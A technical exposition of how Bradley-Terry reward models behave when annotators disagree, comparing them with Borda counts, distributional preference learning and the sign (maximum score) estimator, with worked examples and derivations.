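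A Bradley-Terry model can fit the data well even when annotators disagree and its scores don't equal mean utility. In the population that Gölz and colleagues constructed, annotators split 50/50 on every pair. A model with equal scores matches those splits exactly, although one response has more than twice the mean utility of the others.

One way to guarantee a fit is to draw winners and losers independently. If, for a given prompt, every preferred response comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and every rejected response comes from another, $p_-$, then Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry holds with the score

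$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

Suppose the preferred responses are 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and the rejected ones are 20% A, 30% B and 50% C. A's score is $\ln(50/20)$, or 0.92, and B's is 0. When A is compared with B, A is preferred with probability $(0.5 \times 0.3)/(0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.2)$, or 71%, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for a score difference of 0.92.

A developer can make the preferred and rejected responses independent by having a strong language model write all the preferred ones and a weak model write all the rejected ones. The scores then measure how typical a response is of the strong model rather than the weak one, and do not reflect anyone's utility. The responses are not independent if someone produces each preferred response by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues take strong dependence of this kind as a sign that Bradley-Terry may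 be misspecified.

A good Bradley-Terry fit would be only weak evidence that winners and losers are independent, because independence is sufficient for the fit but not necessary. If a prompt has just two responses, the winner determines the loser, so the two are completely dependent, yet Bradley-Terry can fit any split of the labels. The theorem therefore has only a weaker converse. When Bradley-Terry fits, some dataset with independent winners and losers would have the same choice shares, but the winners and losers in the developer's own dataset may not be independent.

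### The choice of pairs changes the answer

When no scores can reproduce the choice shares, the estimator settles for the closest ones it can find, and the loss function determines what "closest" means. Let $q$ be the frequency with which the dataset compares a given pair, $p$ the share of those labels that favour A, and $\hat p = \sigma(r(A)-r(B))$ the predicted share. The pair contributes

$$q\,\big[-p\log \hat p - (1-p)\log(1-\hat p)\big]$$

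to the average loss. The bracket is equal to the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, which the scores can't affect, plus the KL divergence from $p$ to $\hat p$:

$$p\log\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}$$

The Bradley-Terry estimator therefore minimises the average KL divergence between true and predicted choice shares, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Pukdee and colleagues call this a KL projection. The weights don't matter if the model is right, because the divergence can then reach zero on every pair. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair worsens it on another, and common pairs have more influence on the estimate.

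The weights can change which response comes first. In the earlier population, 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If every label follows the annotator's ranking, A beats B in 60% of labels, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in all of them. When the three pairs are equally common, the fit scores B 0.31 above A and A 1.24 above C. It therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although B loses 60% of those comparisons. This error occurs because raising B's score improves the fit to the comparisons with C, which B always wins.

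If the developer collects more comparisons of A with B, the scores change even though the annotators and their opinions stay the same. When those comparisons are twice as common as each of the other two kinds, A and B get equal scores. When they are four times as common, A leads by 0.19.

Collecting more labels will not reveal this kind of problem, because the scores still converge smoothly. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues distorted a set of Bradley-Terry choice shares without changing the best-fitting scores, then trained models on samples from the original and the distorted shares. As the number of labels grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the scores fell from about 0.25 to 0.07 on the distorted data and from 0.24 to 0.10 on the original data. The average error in predicted choice shares fell to 2.8 percentage points on the original data, but only to 6.6 points on the distorted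 data.

A developer could choose a target that doesn't depend on how often each pair appears. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) converts each choice share to log-odds and finds the scores whose differences best fit those log-odds in squared error, weighting all pairs equally. This target is well defined whether or not Bradley-Terry holds, but it is sensitive to near-unanimous pairs. B's perfect record against C has infinite log-odds, so the method has to cap the share. Capping it at 99% puts B ahead of A by 1.13, while capping it at 99.9% increases the lead to 1.90.

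### Decisive annotators count for less

For the linear reward model, Aouad and colleagues derive a formula for how each annotator's utility vector affects the Bradley-Terry estimate. The formula holds when the feature differences $X$ are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

The derivation starts from the condition that predicted and observed choices match on average, weighted by feature differences. Writing the observed choices as an average over annotators turns it into

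$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top\hat\beta)\,X\big] = \mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top\beta)\,X\big]$$

Stein's lemma, which comes from integrating by parts against the normal density, gives $\mathbb{E}[g(X)\,X] = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(X)]$ for any smooth function $g$ that doesn't grow too fast. The gradient of $\sigma(X^\top\beta)$ is $\sigma'(X^\top\beta)\,\beta$. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ leaves

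$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X^\top\hat\beta)\big]\;\hat\beta = \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big], \qquad w(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)\big]$$

The factor in front of $\hat\beta$ is positive, so the estimate points in the same direction as a weighted mean of the annotators' utility vectors.

The slope $\sigma'(t)$ equals $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, which is the variance of a binary choice made with probability $\sigma(t)$. So the weight $w(\beta)$ is the variance of an annotator's choice, averaged over pairs. An annotator who chooses at random has the maximum weight of 0.25, and one whose choice is nearly certain on almost every pair has a weight near zero.

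The weight depends on the annotator only through the spread of their utility differences, $s = \sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta}$. The last column of the table gives the weight times the spread, which shows how strongly the annotator influences the estimate.

| Spread of utility differences, $s$ | Weight, $w$ | Pull, $w \times s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 |
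| 5 | 0.075 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |

When feature differences are normally distributed, an annotator's contribution $w(\beta)\beta$ levels off at about 0.40 as their utilities grow, because the weight falls in proportion to $1/s$ while the vector grows in proportion to $s$. Aouad and colleagues state that the contribution goes to zero, so that the estimator ignores the people who care most, but that isn't right in this case. Even very decisive people hesitate over pairs that are close enough, and those pairs keep their contribution above zero. If everyone in the population is very decisive, the estimator in effect shrinks each person's vector to the same length and then averages.

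The Bradley-Terry estimator gives more decisive annotators less weight than mean utility does. Whether this is a defect depends on why they are more decisive. If they care more about the responses, a utilitarian should count them more, and the estimator is wrong to discount them. But mean utility also gives extra influence to people who just label more carefully, and the estimator's reweighting removes some of that influence.

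### A symmetric population that the fit gets wrong

Aouad and colleagues also give a fairer test of the Bradley-Terry estimator than the blunt answer, which no method could have got right. Half of the annotators have the utility vector $(2,-1)$ and half have $(0,1)$. If the two features are detail and warmth, the first group likes detail and dislikes warmth, and the second likes warmth and doesn't care about detail. The mean is $(1,0)$, so the population as a whole values detail and is neutral about warmth. The deviations from the mean are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which satisfy the symmetry assumption.

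Let the two feature differences be independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The detail-lovers have a spread of $\sqrt5$ and a weight of 0.141. The warmth-lovers have a spread of 1 and a weight of 0.207. The estimate is therefore proportional to

$$0.141\,(2,-1) + 0.207\,(0,1) = (0.282,\ 0.065)$$

up to rounding. The angle between this vector and $(1,0)$ is $\arctan(0.065/0.282)$, or about 13 degrees. Because the features here vary equally in every direction, the conversion from angle to disagreement rate is exact, and the estimate picks the wrong winner in $13/180$, or 7%, of pairs. Unlimited data would not reduce either number.

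Solving for the length as well gives an estimate of about $(0.62, 0.14)$. The reward model would favour the warmer of two equally detailed responses, although annotators split exactly 50/50 on such pairs. Its positive weight on warmth comes from pairs that also differ in detail. On those pairs, annotators who dislike warmth are often already certain of their choice based on detail, so a change in warmth rarely changes their label.

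The bias is easier to see after splitting the weighted mean into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[w(\beta)\,\beta] = \mathbb{E}[w(\beta)]\;\bar\beta + \mathrm{Cov}\big(w(\beta),\beta\big)$$

The estimated direction is wrong when annotators' decisiveness is correlated with what they want, as it is here, where people who dislike warmth are more decisive. Heterogeneity alone does not distort the direction. If everyone is equally decisive, all the weights are equal and the direction is correct. For Ana and Ben, whose vectors $(2,1)$ and $(1,-3)$ differ a lot in direction but less in length, the error is about 8 degrees.

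Aouad and colleagues also give a condition under which the bias disappears when the features are independent with equal variance. Each annotator's deviation from the mean utility vector has a component along that vector and a component perpendicular to it. The estimated direction is correct if, among annotators with the same component along the mean, the perpendicular component is symmetric about zero. Each annotator then has a mirror image across the mean vector whose utility vector has the same length and so the same weight, and their perpendicular contributions cancel. Adding two more groups to the example, $(2,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, would satisfy this condition.

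Aouad and colleagues rightly call the condition stringent. It requires more than the symmetry assumption, which allows deviations along the mean to be correlated with deviations across it. If utility vectors are normally distributed, the condition holds only when the two are uncorrelated, and there is no particular reason to expect that of real people's utilities.

### Borda counts

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, drop the convenient assumption of normally distributed features and use no features at all. They take a finite list of responses, give each its own score, and assume unlimited labels on uniformly sampled pairs. The loss includes a small penalty on large scores so that a unique solution always exists. They prove that the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count, the share of comparisons each response wins.

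The proof needs only the slope of the loss. At the minimum, leaving aside the small penalty, the number of wins that the scores predict for each response equals the number it actually gets:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The penalty doesn't disturb the order. In the 60/40 example, the Borda counts are 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C, and the fitted scores came out in that order. They stopped doing so when comparisons of A with B became more common, because the theorem needs every pair to be equally likely.

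The theorem shows that the Bradley-Terry estimator can be wrong even when the majority is right on every pair. Suppose the 60% value A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. Mean utility is 1.8 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. In each pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher mean utility, but the fit ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that such cases exist.

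They also give a condition under which the order is right. An annotator's deviations from the mean utility of each response must be independent and identically distributed across responses. Each choice share then depends only on the difference between the two responses' mean utilities. This condition fits random noise well but lasting differences in taste poorly. An annotator who dislikes warmth will value every warm response less than the average annotator does, so their deviations for those responses are correlated.

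Siththaranjan and colleagues explain how the Borda count treats strong preferences by writing it as an average percentile. A response's percentile for one annotator is the share of all responses that the annotator likes less, and the Borda count averages this share over annotators. Multiplying all of an annotator's utilities by ten leaves their percentiles unchanged. A response that an annotator hates can't fall below their zeroth percentile, just as a very decisive annotator's influence levels off in the linear model. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat this limit as simply bad, because a method that gave full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous if it catered to the people who held them.

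As in Borda voting, where this is a known weakness, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretend to rank B last, B's count falls from 70% to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. An annotator who preferred A and knew how the developer used the labels would have a reason to mark B down.

### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, and ordinary lapses. To detect it, they use distributional preference learning (DPL), which trains a reward model to output a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score.

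In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$ for each response. It treats a comparison as one draw from each response's normal distribution, with the larger draw winning. If an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\tau(a)^2+\tau(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version replaces the normal curve with probabilities on a grid of utility values, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate. A summary statistic, $r^2$, measures how much of the variation in utility comes from differences between responses and how much from the spread within each response:

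$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\tau(a)^2]}$$

A low value suggests that hidden context has a large effect.

In a test on artificial data, each response is a number between 0 and 1. For responses below 0.8, every annotator's utility equals that number. For responses of 0.8 or more, half of the annotators get twice that utility and the rest get none, so the mean utility still equals the number. A response of 0.9 has the same Borda count as a response of 0.4, because half of the annotators rank the 0.9 response at the bottom. A standard reward model learned scores close to the Borda counts. Distributional preference learning (DPL) gave the responses above 0.8 a wide distribution, which would alert a developer to look at them.

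For real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators labelled half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. When the halves are combined, the criterion used for each comparison becomes a hidden context, but one the researchers know.

| Training data | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, grid version |
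|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two objectives lowers $r^2$ in both versions. But the normal version's value for the mixed data equals the grid version's value for harmlessness alone, so no single threshold separates clean from mixed data in both versions. $r^2$ also can't distinguish lasting disagreement from noise, because DPL uses only pairwise labels.

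Using the spread can also make a reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a language model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. A standard reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of prompts. The grid version of DPL did worse, at 32%, when they ranked responses by the mean. When they ranked pessimistically, by the first percentile of each distribution, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. They did not train a language model on the new scores.

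### Near-certain preferences

A Bradley-Terry model also has to predict choices on pairs that nobody has labelled, and small errors can become large in these predictions. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study three responses, A, B and C, where the data compare A with C and C with B but never A with B. The model calculates the odds of A being preferred to B by multiplying the odds of A over C by the odds of C over B.

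If A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, the odds are 99 and 0.0204. Their product is 2.02, so the model predicts that A beats B 67% of the time. If the first share were 98.01%, the prediction would be 50%. If it were 99.99%, the prediction would be 99.5% (the paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995). A change of one percentage point either way moves the prediction from a coin toss to near certainty. In general, the rate at which the prediction for A against B changes with the share for A against C is

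$$\frac{p_{CB}(1-p_{CB})}{\big(p_{AC}+p_{CB}-2p_{AC}\,p_{CB}-1\big)^2}$$

which is about 22 in this case and has no upper limit as the shares approach 0 and 1.

When annotators nearly all agree, a small minority can greatly change the fitted difference. Suppose everyone values A at 9.2 more than C, which gives A 99.99% of the labels. If one annotator in a hundred felt just as strongly the other way, A's share would fall to 99% and the fitted difference to 4.6, while mean utility would fall only to 9.0. A similar share of careless clicks would lower the fitted difference by as much.

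Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity occurs with any smooth, symmetric link function that depends only on score differences and rises from 0 to 1, so switching from the logistic curve to Thurstone's probit would not remove it. They find that models of longer rankings are less sensitive, but longer rankings cost more to collect.

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They fixed one pair at 99% and varied another from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. The model's preference on the pair missing from the data swung from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over comparatively small changes in the training data. Some of the swings happened outside the region where the theory predicts them, so the experiment supports the general worry more than the exact formula. They suspect that the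 mismatch may be due to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation.

### The case for Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry estimator is still a reasonable default, because it is easy to compute. The second derivative of the loss with respect to a score difference is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is always positive, so the loss is convex in the scores and in the weights of a linear head. With a small penalty on large scores, there is exactly one minimum, and standard methods find it. This guarantee doesn't hold when a whole neural network is trained, because its features change, but the loss still gives a useful gradient on every label. Minimising the number of wrong predictions directly, as the sign estimator does, is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in the worst case.

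The fitted model also predicts what share of annotators will choose each option in a pair. Because the fit is a KL projection, these predictions are as close to the real shares, in KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the data, as any Bradley-Terry model can get. A developer who wants to forecast annotators' choices, or to find the pairs on which they are likely to split, needs these predictions and may not need mean utility.

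When annotators share the same tastes, maximum likelihood has the lowest variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve with a large number of labels. A little heterogeneity introduces little bias, because the bias shrinks roughly with the square of the differences between annotators. Smaller deviations make the weights more equal and also reduce the distortion that unequal weights cause. In the example with detail and warmth, the angular error is 28 degrees if the deviations from the mean are twice as large, 13 degrees as given, and 4 degrees if they are half as large. With only two features and the smallest deviations, it would take roughly 1,300 labels for the standard error of the fitted direction to fall to 4 degrees. With fewer labels, sampling error would matter at least as much as bias.

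## The sign estimator

When annotators differ a lot and labels are plentiful, bias makes up most of the Bradley-Terry estimator's error. The sign estimator removes that bias if annotators' deviations from mean utility are symmetric. Its loss depends only on whether the reward model scores the preferred response higher, not on the size of the gap.

### The 0-1 loss

As before, $Y$ is 1 when the annotator picks A and 0 when they pick B. The sign estimator is the reward function that minimises the 0-1 loss:

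$$\mathcal{L}_{0\text{-}1}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2Y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)\big]$$

The factor $2Y-1$ is +1 if A wins and −1 if B wins. Each label therefore contributes −1 if the higher-scoring response won and +1 if it lost. The loss equals twice the share of wrongly predicted labels, minus 1. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, every reward model that scores A higher has a loss of −0.46 on that pair, whether the scores differ by 0.01 or 10.

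### Why the majority is right under symmetry

Take one pair and write annotator $i$'s utility difference between A and B as $\Delta + \varepsilon_i$, where $\Delta$ is the mean utility difference and $\varepsilon_i$ is the annotator's deviation from it. The symmetry assumption is that $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ have the same distribution. The share of labels that favour A is

$$p = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta+\varepsilon)\big]$$

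By symmetry, replacing $\varepsilon$ with $-\varepsilon$ leaves this average unchanged, so $p$ also equals $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta-\varepsilon)]$. The logistic curve satisfies $\sigma(-t) = 1-\sigma(t)$, which turns $\sigma(\Delta-\varepsilon)$ into $1-\sigma(\varepsilon-\Delta)$. Averaging the two expressions for $p$ and subtracting one half gives

$$p - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\varepsilon+\Delta)-\sigma(\varepsilon-\Delta)\big]$$

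Because $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, the bracket has the same sign as $\Delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, and is zero if $\Delta$ is zero. So A wins a majority of labels exactly when its mean utility is higher.

The population with utility vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ for detail and warmth illustrates the proof. Suppose the first response has 0.4 more units of detail and 2 fewer units of warmth than the second. The detail-lovers value it 2.8 higher and choose it 94% of the time, while the warmth-lovers value it 2 lower and choose it 12% of the time. The first response wins 53.1% of labels, and its mean utility is 0.4 higher, but the Bradley-Terry estimate for this population, $(0.62, 0.14)$, gives it a slightly lower score than the second.

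The proof requires only that the link function be increasing and symmetric about one half, so it also works for Thurstone's probit. Any two equally weighted annotators, such as Ana and Ben, satisfy the symmetry assumption about annotators because their deviations from their average are equal and opposite. The assumption is restrictive only in larger or unequally weighted populations.

### Order and direction

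On a pair where a share $p$ of labels favours A, scoring the majority's choice higher gives a loss of $-|2p-1|$, and scoring it lower gives $+|2p-1|$. Under the symmetry assumption, mean utility ranks the majority's choice higher on every pair, so no reward model can have a lower loss than mean utility. This holds however often each pair appears in the data, because mean utility minimises the loss on every pair at once. This is the main difference from the Bradley-Terry fit, where changing the mix of pairs could change which response ranked first.

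For general utilities with no features, minimising the 0-1 loss recovers only the order of responses by mean utility. Suppose half of all annotators value three responses A, B and C at 5, 1 and 0, and the other half value them at −2, 1 and 0. The mean utilities are 1.5, 1 and 0. A wins 51.5% of labels against B and 55.6% against C, and B wins 73.1% against C. The sign estimator therefore ranks them A, B, C. Any scores in that order minimise the loss equally well, including (3, 2, 1) and (100, 1, 0). The Bradley-Terry estimator ranks B first when the pairs are equally common, because B's Borda count is 61% and A's is 54%.

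A linear reward model must compute all its scores from one weight vector. Changing that vector's length doesn't change which option wins, so Aouad and colleagues fix the length at 1 and estimate only the direction. If the feature differences are varied enough, only the direction of the mean utility vector minimises the loss.

To see why variety matters, suppose Ana and Ben compare responses that each have zero or one unit of detail and zero or one unit of warmth. Every feature difference is then −1, 0 or 1. Their majority choices show that detail has a positive weight and warmth has a negative weight of smaller magnitude. The true ratio of warmth's weight to detail's is −0.67, but every ratio between 0 and −1 predicts the same winners, so more labels on these pairs would not narrow the range.

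Aouad and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the feature differences have a density that stays above some positive number in a region around zero. The wedges of pairs on which two weight vectors disagree meet at zero, so this region contains part of them however thin they are, and some pairs in the data will distinguish the two vectors. Under symmetry, the condition is stronger than necessary for the sign estimator. Whether $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ is positive depends only on the direction of $x$, so larger differences would also work if they pointed in every direction.

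Labels split almost evenly on the pairs that distinguish two similar vectors, so each of these labels carries little information. The estimator therefore converges slowly, at a cube-root rate.

### How disagreement flattens the choice curve

A population with normally distributed utility vectors shows what goes wrong with the logistic fit and why the 50% point survives. Let the vectors have mean $\bar\beta$ and covariance matrix $\Omega$. For a feature difference $x$, annotators' utility differences are then normal with mean $m = \langle x,\bar\beta\rangle$ and standard deviation $s = \sqrt{x^\top\Omega\,x}$. The share of labels that favour the first response is approximately

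$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

Disagreement flattens the curve by dividing the mean difference by a number greater than 1. That number depends on $x$, so the curve is flatter for some pairs than for others.

| Standard deviation of utility differences, $s$ | Share if mean difference is 0 | If it is 1 | If it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 64.8% | 87.0% |
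| 5 | 50% | 57.5% | 71.4% |

A mean utility difference of 3 on a divisive pair produces a smaller majority than a difference of 1 on a pair where everyone agrees. When disagreement varies across pairs, the size of a majority is therefore a poor guide to the size of the difference, but the majority still reliably prefers the option with the higher mean utility.

The Bradley-Terry estimator uses the size of the majority, so it gives too little weight to divisive features. Suppose everybody gives detail a weight of 1, while weights on warmth are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. If the feature differences are independent and normal with variance 1, the Bradley-Terry estimator gives warmth only about half the weight it gives detail, even though their mean weights are equal, while the sign estimator converges to equal weights.

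### Maximum score estimation

The idea dates to Manski (1975), *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, which introduced the maximum score estimator to econometrics. In its binary version, a person chooses the first option when $\langle X,\beta\rangle + U \ge 0$, where $U$ stands for everything the researcher can't observe. Manski (1985) requires only that $U$ have a median of zero for every value of $X$, so the spread and shape of $U$ can change with $X$.

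In preference data, $U$ combines an annotator's deviation from the mean with the random noise in that one choice. Both parts are symmetric about zero under the symmetry assumption, so $U$ has a median of zero, as Manski requires. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) writes the estimator as

$$\hat b = \arg\max_b \sum_{i=1}^n (2Y_i-1)\,\mathbf{1}\{\langle X_i,b\rangle \ge 0\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from exact ties, the sign of a number is twice this indicator minus 1. Substituting that into the 0-1 loss gives the same maximisation problem, so the two estimators are the same in the linear case. Farias calls the sign estimator a "potentially surprising repurposing" of Manski's.

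Manski's conditions for identification also resemble those for preference data. According to *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019), he required that no feature be a combination of the others and that at least one continuous feature vary over a wide enough range. The continuous feature serves the same purpose as variety in the feature differences with preference data.

A majority chooses the first option when the median of $\langle X,\beta\rangle + U$ is positive. *Maximum Score Methods* (Sherman, 2018) therefore relates maximum score estimation to quantile regression, which estimates medians and other quantiles instead of means. The sign estimator recovers mean utility only because the mean and median are equal in a symmetric population.

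Economists soon found the estimator awkward to use. Its objective is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no direction to move in. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced each step with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$\hat b_{\text{smooth}} = \arg\max_b \sum_{i=1}^n (2Y_i-1)\,H\!\left(\frac{\langle X_i,b\rangle}{h_n}\right)$$

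Here $H$ is the smooth curve and $h_n$ sets its width, which shrinks towards zero as the number of observations grows. Horowitz allows arbitrary heteroskedasticity, meaning that the spread of $U$ can vary with $X$ in any way. The normally distributed population above is an example, since the amount of disagreement varies from pair to pair.

In *The ET Interview* with Lee (2024), Horowitz said that the sum of indicator functions was hard to compute and made the estimates converge slowly, with a very complicated limiting distribution. The smoothed estimates are approximately normal in large samples, so researchers can use ordinary standard errors. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) reports that the classical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting on resampled data, can behave erratically with estimators like the unsmoothed one.

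Preference labels may not be independent, because one annotator labels many pairs and one prompt can appear in many comparisons. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) proves that the maximum score estimator can still be consistent when observations are dependent along several dimensions, such as annotator and prompt. A developer can therefore justify the estimator's target without assuming that all labels are independent, although the dependence affects the estimate's precision.

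### Training with a steepening sigmoid

Aouad and colleagues train the sign estimator with a smoothed objective much like Horowitz's. They replace the sign function with a scaled sigmoid:

$$\mathrm{sign}(t) \approx 2\sigma(\lambda t)-1$$

The steepness $\lambda$ is the inverse of Horowitz's width. In terms of the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, minimising the new loss is the same as minimising the average of

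$$-\,\sigma\big(\lambda\,(r(y_c)-r(y_r))\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss for the same label is $-\log\sigma(r(y_c)-r(y_r))$, so switching to the sign estimator means dropping the logarithm and multiplying the score difference by $\lambda$ in the training code. The reward model's architecture and the labels stay the same.

Training starts with $\lambda = 1$ and multiplies it repeatedly by 1.02 until it reaches 15, which takes 137 increases. Aouad and colleagues found that values a little above 10 were enough, because the sigmoid flattens quickly. The table shows why they don't start with $\lambda$ that high. It gives the size of the loss's slope, which is how strongly one label changes the fitted score difference.

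| Size of score difference | Bradley-Terry, label agrees | Bradley-Terry, label disagrees | Sign, $\lambda=1$ | Sign, $\lambda=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0 |

In the Bradley-Terry fit, a label that contradicts a large score difference has the most influence. With the steepest sigmoid, it has almost none, and only pairs that the reward model scores as near ties still affect the fit. Nearly all pairs contribute at a steepness of 1, but starting at 15 would leave most of them with no effect before the model had learned anything.

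Stopping the increase in $\lambda$ too early would leave a bias. In the population with vectors $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, with independent normal features of variance 1 and a weight vector of length 1, the Bradley-Terry estimator is 13 degrees off. The smoothed loss gives the same direction as $\lambda$ approaches zero. With unlimited labels, its error is about 10 degrees at $\lambda=1$, about 2 degrees at $\lambda=5$ and less than half a degree at $\lambda=15$. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* makes the same point about a closely related estimator for median regression, which is consistent only if the smoothing width shrinks to zero.

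The right final value of $\lambda$ depends on the size of the scores, because only the product of $\lambda$ and the score difference matters. If typical score differences were 0.01, $\lambda = 15$ would leave the sigmoid nearly linear over that range. Fixing the length of the weight vector helps, but a developer with different features would still have to check that the sigmoid is steep enough for most pairs.

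The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also has to be retuned when switching from Bradley-Terry to the sign estimator. Aouad and colleagues tried values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ for each estimator and settled on $10^{-4}$ for Bradley-Terry and $10^{-2}$, a hundred times higher, for the sign estimator. They attribute the higher rate to the sign estimator's loss being bounded, whereas the logistic loss can grow without limit.

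### Why a convex loss brings the bias back

Machine-learning practitioners often replace the 0-1 loss with a convex loss that is easier to minimise, such as the logistic loss or the hinge loss, which rises linearly once a prediction falls short of a set margin. But the logistic loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, so using it here would give the Bradley-Terry estimator.

The usual justification for a substitute is classification calibration, the property that minimising a suitable convex loss gives the correct sign everywhere if the model can represent any function. For the logistic loss, the best prediction on each pair is the log-odds of the choice share, which is positive exactly when the majority favours the first response. Under the symmetry assumption, a model that matched these log-odds on every pair would always pick the right winner.

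Aouad and colleagues point out that this justification fails here because heterogeneity makes the model misspecified. A linear reward model can't reproduce log-odds that flatten by different amounts on different pairs, so minimizing the logistic loss means balancing errors on some pairs against errors on others. The logistic loss is high when a label contradicts a large score difference, and reducing it may require predicting the wrong winner on a close pair. The 0-1 loss is the same for every wrong label, so a large score difference doesn't create this tradeoff.

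A larger neural network would not solve the problem, because its prediction for a pair would still depend only on the difference between two scores. In the example with responses valued at 5, 1 and 0 or at −2, 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry estimator could already set all three scores freely, and it still put B first. A network that took both responses as input and predicted the winner directly could match every choice share, but it wouldn't give each response a score.

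The 0-1 loss makes the optimisation problem harder. Wang (1995) observes that maximum score methods are difficult to compute and can have several local optima, and that both problems get worse with more variables or more data. Wang was writing about economic datasets, while the reward models of Aouad and colleagues have 2,880 weights. Gradient descent can settle on a poor direction that no small change would improve, and the result can depend on the starting point and how quickly $\lambda$ rises.

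Even an exact search wouldn't find a unique best weight vector in a finite dataset, because changing the weights slightly usually doesn't change any predicted winner. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* describes a set of best estimates that shrinks to a point as the data grow. The consistency proof by Aouad and colleagues covers every member of this set, but gradient descent with $\lambda$ stopped at 15 may reach a weight vector outside the set, which the proof doesn't cover. A sensible precaution would be to train from several starting points, including the Bradley-Terry estimate, and keep the result that predicts the most labels correctly.

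### Losing the scale of rewards

The sign estimator's scores predict which of two responses a majority of annotators will prefer, but not how large that majority will be. Under Bradley-Terry, a score difference of 1 predicts that 73% of annotators will choose the higher-scoring response. Applying the same formula to the sign estimator's scores would have no basis in the data, because doubling every score would change that 73% to 88% without changing the loss.

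A developer who generates ten responses and keeps the best one needs only the order of the rewards, not their scale. Held-out pairwise accuracy also depends only on predicted winners. But a developer needs probabilities to check the model's calibration, or to collect more labels for pairs with uncertain predictions.

A developer could restore some of this afterwards by choosing the multiplier that best fits the labels under the logistic loss. Rescaling would not change any winner, and it would bring the predicted shares closer to the real ones on average. But it couldn't correct for disagreement that varies between pairs, and it wouldn't recover the scale of mean utility. For example, if $s$ were 5 on every pair, a mean difference of 1 would produce a 57.5% share, which the logistic curve converts into a score difference of 0.30.

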